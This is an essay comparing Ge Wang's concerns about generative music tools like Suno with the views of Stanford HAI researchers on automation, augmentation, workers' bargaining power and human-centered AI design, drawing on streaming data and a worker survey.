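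Some kinds of sung input require more of the user than others. A user who hums a tune into a voice memo as a starting point has to come up with that tune. The Voices feature requires less, because once Suno has a recording of the user's voice, it can put that voice into new songs that the user might never sing.

The 90% figure doesn't show how many people work like this, because it also counts people who type one line and stop. Two well-known Suno acts show how much the effort can vary. The poet behind Xania Monet had been writing poems for a decade before she turned them into songs with Suno. Christopher Townsend created the fictional gospel singer Solomon Ray within days of downloading Suno. He uses ChatGPT to write the lyrics, Suno to make the songs and other AI tools to produce the cover art and videos, and the music has topped Billboard charts.

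Suno also reaches people who would otherwise make no music. Jonathan Wyner, a professor of music production at the Berklee College of Music, told the Associated Press that AI makes music more accessible to people who want to make it. Wang seems too quick to dismiss talk of democratising music as hand-waving. Someone who works two jobs may never have time to learn an instrument, and someone who can't move their hands may be unable to play most instruments.

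Instruments that adapt to the player are another option, like the guitar effect that a student in Wang's course controlled with his mouth. They preserve more of the experience of playing than Suno does, but somebody has to build them and the player has to learn them, while people can use Suno right away. Some of what people get from Suno also has little to do with difficulty. Shulman said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before the interview, and that they meant a lot to him although almost nobody else would want to hear them.

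### The fear of generic music

Wang worries about listeners as well as musicians. On the Stanford Engineering podcast, he called it a huge ethical concern that companies train AI on artists' work without consent or payment. Worse, he said, AI might replace artists with music that is "far more generic and far less interesting", and the world might accept this because it made somebody a lot of money. Paying artists would not remove this second worry. Suno trained its newest models partly on music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, but the music they generate could still be dull.

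The streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams, so AI has so far replaced little of what people hear.

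Deezer's figures may understate the demand, because it keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It also sells the technology that detects them, so it has an interest in presenting them as a problem. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of those who use streaming services thought they had none. One track is a low threshold, but many people evidently play AI music without knowing it.

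In the same survey, 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic music to streaming services. An earlier test by Deezer makes that forecast harder to interpret. When people heard two AI songs and one human song, 97% could not tell which was which. If AI songs are generic, either most listeners don't notice or the human song sounded generic too.

Suno could plausibly make music more alike. Suppose 60% of users prefer the version of a song with a big final chorus. A model that learns to produce the preferred version may put a big final chorus in nearly every song, including those for the other 40%. Suno has features that work against this, such as a less predictable model called v6-wild and custom models that subscribers can tune to their own recordings, but it offers both only to people who pay. In the January 2025 interview, Shulman himself complained that pop songs had become much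 more alike in melody, harmony and structure, and he blamed musicians' efforts to suit social media algorithms.

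## How his view compares with others at Stanford HAI

In an interview with Stanford HAI when he became one of its associate directors in 2023, Wang said that the institute had hundreds of millions of dollars in funding and that its corporate and academic interests were growing more aligned, "for better or for worse". He asked whether the institute should exist in its present form if people there weren't willing to examine what they were doing.

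He especially wanted them to question the assumptions that engineers should automate whatever they can and that optimization is the highest goal of engineering. He suggested aiming for the flourishing of people and the planet instead. Engineers can only optimize what someone has chosen to measure. If a company optimized a music app for songs finished per hour, the app would score better as people spent less time on each song, even if they enjoyed that time.

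Wang complained that engineers think they are designing for social good when mostly they make something slightly more convenient, which is good for business. He gave no example of a company influencing HAI's research. He also questioned the institute's name. He said people at HAI hadn't figured out what "human-centered" means and perhaps should be "humanistic" instead, since he wasn't sure that humans deserve to be at the centre of a planet they share with other life. He didn't develop this point, and his own case for tools rests on what people get from them.

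### The discussion series

Wang put similar questions to his colleagues in the series he led with Vanessa Parli. Stanford HAI announced it in October 2023 as a three-part pilot with a live audience. The preamble describes Stanford as a "bubble" whose technologists are too sure of themselves. Its working definition of intelligence is "having the means to achieve what you desire", and its working definition of wisdom is the capacity to assess both the desires and the means.

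By these definitions, Suno offers intelligence to someone who wants a song by dinner, but it takes wisdom to ask whether they want to have a song or to write one. This is why Wang doesn't expect better AI to settle his question. Even if a system met every request perfectly, people would still have to work out what to request. But a chatbot could help with that too, by asking a would-be songwriter what she hopes to get out of the song.

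The guests included some of HAI's leaders. The computer scientist James Landay and the historian Jessica Riskin joined Stanford HAI's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI in the Research World?* (2023) in November. Srinija Srinivasan was the guest for Stanford HAI's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI in the Creative World?* (2023) that December. Christopher Manning, another associate director of HAI, and Mark Algee-Hewitt, who teaches English at Stanford, joined Stanford HAI's *What Do We (Really) Want from AI and the Humanities?* (2024). The event pages don't include the guests' arguments, but the 2023 pages link to recordings.

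### What "human-centered" means

HAI's founders had used the word "humanistic" five years before Wang proposed it. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative* (2018), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy wrote that the next frontier in AI "cannot simply be technological" and must also be humanistic. They wanted AI to have more of the versatility and depth of the human intellect, and they wanted researchers to study its effects on society as it developed. They believed its ultimate purpose should be to enhance our humanity rather than replace it.

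Wang could accept most of this, but the aim of humanlike intelligence is harder for him to accept because he thinks the field has put too much weight on making machines indistinguishable from people. When Stanford HAI launched, Li and Etchemendy called for intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence" (*Opening the Gate*, 2019). A program that understood harmony as well as a composer could give a student much better feedback than one that only spotted wrong notes. But it could also do her exercises for her, and the founders don't say how to get the better feedback without this problem.

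Landay, who co-founded HAI and now directs it, has tried to turn "human-centered" into a way of designing. The abstract of his talk in Stanford HAI's *“AI For Good” Isn’t Good Enough* (2024) describes three levels. Designers consider users' needs and abilities and test designs with users, involve affected communities from an early stage, and forecast the system's effects on society throughout the project.

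Landay's example in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022) is the self-driving car. The driver needs a usable console, and the car has to work safely around cyclists and pedestrians. He also cited a Texas study predicting that such cars would make congestion worse because people would move farther from work, and asked whether the money should go to public transport instead.

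This is close to the guitarist's question of whether the thing is worth building at all. But Landay's reason is a harm to other people that researchers can estimate. The guitarist's question would still arise if the composing machine harmed nobody.

At the same conference, Jodi Forlizzi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example of what designers miss when they consider only the user. A casino replaced its bartenders with automated systems, and the cocktail servers complained of poor drinks, slow service and fewer tips.

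Landay came closest to Wang's view in his Stanford HAI essay *Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI* (2019), published seven months before Wang's essay on the Big Red Button. He complained that computing systems are "often starkly binary", either leaving every decision to the user or shutting the user out. He wanted AI to improve what people do "by helping us do it better ourselves". But one of his examples is a home assistant that tells people the price of a rug they point at, which sounds like the slight gain in convenience that Wang complains about.

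### Lost wages and lost craft

In the 2023 interview, Wang said that people who never question the goal of humanlike AI "fall into the Turing trap". That phrase comes from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a senior fellow at HAI, though Wang didn't name him. The phrase refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson worried about workers' bargaining power, while Wang worried about the craft people lose when AI writes for them.

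Brynjolfsson's mechanism starts with what an employer could do without the worker. The most that a company would pay someone is

maximum fee = what the company earns with her − what it earns without her

Suppose a jingle is worth $1,000 to a company and only one composer can write it. She could ask for almost $1,000. If a generator can make an equally good jingle for $10, the company can earn $990 without her, so she can't ask for more than $10. Now suppose a new tool lets her make a soundtrack worth $1,500 that the generator can't make alone. She could ask for up to $510, the difference between $1,500 and the $990 the company could earn from the generator's jingle.

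The example also shows a weakness in relying on augmentation. If a hundred other composers can use the same tool, they will compete with her and push the fee down. Brynjolfsson recognises that people with rare talents gain most when machines take over more tasks.

He then extends the argument to politics. Nobody can buy the knowledge in a worker's head, so power stays spread among many people as long as companies depend on that knowledge. But companies can own knowledge once it is in software. A government could tax the owners and share out the proceeds, but people whose work nobody needed would have little power to stop the payments from being cut. They would be trapped, with no way to improve their position.

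Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value in the long run. He imagines engineers automating every job in ancient Greece, which would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. This resembles Wang's complaint that generative art is an unimaginative use of AI.

Brynjolfsson and Wang disagree about whether to slow down. Brynjolfsson writes that the solution "is not to slow down technology" but to remove the excess incentives to automate. One such incentive is the US tax code, which in 2021 taxed labour income at a top federal rate of 37% and long-term capital gains at a top rate of 20%. Wang hoped that by 2028 people would be much more aware of "the need to slow down" and would ask how they want to live.

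Their worries also don't always apply to the same person. A novelist who has AI write her books may lose her craft even though she keeps her income. A man who hates his data-entry job needs the wages, but he has no craft he wants to protect.

In July 2026 Brynjolfsson helped organise a statement on AI and the economy that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he urged people to guide AI "to complement humans rather than simply imitate them". In August the lab, which he directs, reported no widespread displacement of workers but an "AI employment gap" of 19% for young workers. The gap would fit his mechanism if beginners do the work that AI can most easily copy.

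### What workers want to hand over

The computer scientist Diyi Yang and her colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 US occupations about 844 tasks done on computers (Shao, Zope et al., 2025, *Future of Work with AI Agents*). The workers considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether they feared for their jobs, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted AI to do the task for them.

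The average rating was above 3, the middle of the scale, for 46.1% of all tasks but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. People in that sector often welcomed help with tedious parts of their workflow, though one of them added, "No content creation."

This supports Wang's view that people treat creative work differently. Across all occupations, workers were also less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), so they evidently had other reasons for keeping tasks. Among the 28% who expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI at work, the most common concern was that it wasn't reliable enough.

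Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much human involvement a task needs:

- H1: the AI does the task alone.
- H2: the AI needs a little human input to do its best.
- H3: the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- H5: the AI can't function without continuous human involvement.

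Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, and only editors mostly chose H5. The researchers also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks, and workers generally wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

But the survey asked how much collaboration a task would need "to complete this task effectively", so the ratings bear on Wang's performance argument. An editor who chooses H5 is saying that AI can't edit well without her. If AI learned to edit perfectly, she would have to change her answer to H1, even if she loved editing and wanted to keep doing it. Her answer to the earlier question, about whether she wants AI to take over, is more relevant to the process argument. Some of the ratings are also probably out of date, because the survey ended in May 2025 and AI agents have improved a lot since then.

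Yang raised a problem with human-in-the-loop designs in *Diyi Yang on augmenting capabilities and wellbeing, levels of human agency* (2025), an episode of the podcast Thriving on Overload. When people work with AI, they produce data that developers can use to train it, so automation may take over more of the task, "which might not be what we want". Suno already learns in this way from which version of a song its users prefer.

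Yang's work includes a system that lets counsellors practise on a simulated patient, with feedback from an AI mentor, before they use what they have learned with real people. This is a good example of what Wang wants from a tool, because the counsellor does the practising and keeps the skill. Yang said she hopes people and AI will take on new tasks together. In November 2026 HAI scheduled her and Brynjolfsson for a panel on a new Stanford partnership with the centre that develops O*NET, the database of occupational tasks used in the survey.

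### One songwriter, five answers

The table compares the five views. The middle column is partly inference, since Li and Etchemendy in particular never say who should make the decision.

| | Why keep people involved | Who decides what to automate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Doing some things oneself is part of living well | The person doing the activity, with tools that leave room to choose | People flourish and know what they want from AI |
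| Li and Etchemendy | AI should enhance humanity | Researchers, companies and governments, guided by studies of AI's effects | AI improves the human condition |
| Brynjolfsson | Workers who are needed can insist on a share of the gains | Businesses and inventors, under better incentives | New goods and widely shared prosperity |
| Landay | Designers miss harms when they leave out the people affected | Mixed teams that involve users and communities from the start | Users, communities and society all benefit |
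| Yang and colleagues | Many workers want a partnership, and people with AI can do new things | Workers, task by task, within what AI can do | AI takes the tasks workers want to give up and helps with others |

Suppose a songwriter earns her living from advertising jingles and writes her own songs at weekends. An advertising agency offers her a generator that turns a written brief into a finished song. None of the five has discussed this case, but their general views suggest what they would ask.

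Wang would ask the songwriter which songs she wants to write herself. If the jingles are a chore, he has little reason to object to her generating them, but he would worry if she generated the weekend songs too. Yang would probably divide the job further. The songwriter might hand the invoices to AI, share the arranging with it and write the melody herself.

Brynjolfsson would ask whether the agency still needs the jingle writer. If its staff can type the brief into the generator themselves, her fee will fall towards the generator's price, whether or not she liked writing jingles. Landay would also want to hear from the session singers who record her demos, preferably before anyone built the generator. Li and Etchemendy would favour a version that augmented her, but their principles are too general for her to use in deciding whether to accept this one.

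Suppose the agency offers to keep paying her full fee for choosing the best of ten generated songs, because its clients trust her judgment. Brynjolfsson's worry would mostly disappear as long as that trust lasted. Landay would still ask about the singers, and Yang would want to know whether the songwriter liked working this way. Wang would notice that she was choosing songs instead of writing them. If she was happy with that, he could only warn her that she might miss writing later.

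### Generative models for artists

Other Stanford researchers have built generative models for the kind of work Wang wants to protect. In December 2023, a month after his interview, HAI published an article about the Anticipatory Music Transformer. The composer supplies some notes, such as a melody, and the model writes others to go with them. According to the summary on Stanford HAI's *Arts, Humanities* page, it helps composers "in a way most generative AI cannot". The same page lists Spellburst, which lets artists who work in code explore ideas in ordinary language and then refine them precisely.

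This design is closer to Wang's view than it first appears. The composer can still change any note, which makes it better than a Big Red Button by the principles in Wang's 2019 essay. Wang's own toolkit, ChAI, can also generate melodies. He told Feng in January 2026 that CCRMA was a "rebel alliance" with room for AI in music, as long as AI didn't dictate to anyone.

Still, the model takes over part of the composing, which matters more for a student learning to harmonise a tune than for a composer who already knows how.

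### Has HAI responded?

HAI has given Wang plenty of opportunity to criticise it, both on its website and in discussions that its leaders joined. But it does not appear to have published a direct reply to his questions or changed a policy because of them.

Some of Stanford HAI's later work addresses the same subjects as Wang. According to its *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026), Landay is working to define what "human-centered AI" means in practice, which Wang had said nobody had done. But Landay had been working on this since at least 2022, so it is hard to attribute the work to Wang's criticism. In October 2026, Li and Landay co-chaired a conference whose announcement, Stanford HAI's *Confronting Our AI Future* (2026), called for tools that augment "our purpose, creativity, and independence". That wording is closer to Wang's concerns than the founders'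 2019 phrase "human capabilities".

Wang has called for slowing down, whereas HAI is trying to move faster. Landay said in Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026) that the merged institute would "speed and scale" research and education to match AI's trajectory, with research teams of 20 to 30 people. He argued that the time left to shape AI for the public good had become much shorter. This is a serious objection to Wang's view, because companies will go on building AI while a university reflects. Wang could reply that moving faster is useful only if researchers know what they want.

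HAI also keeps its industry affiliates programme. Li said that the goal wasn't simply to keep pace with industry, and Landay emphasised that open code, data and models set universities apart from AI companies. Openness lets outsiders check the research, but it does less to address Wang's worry about corporate interests, which can also influence what researchers choose to study.
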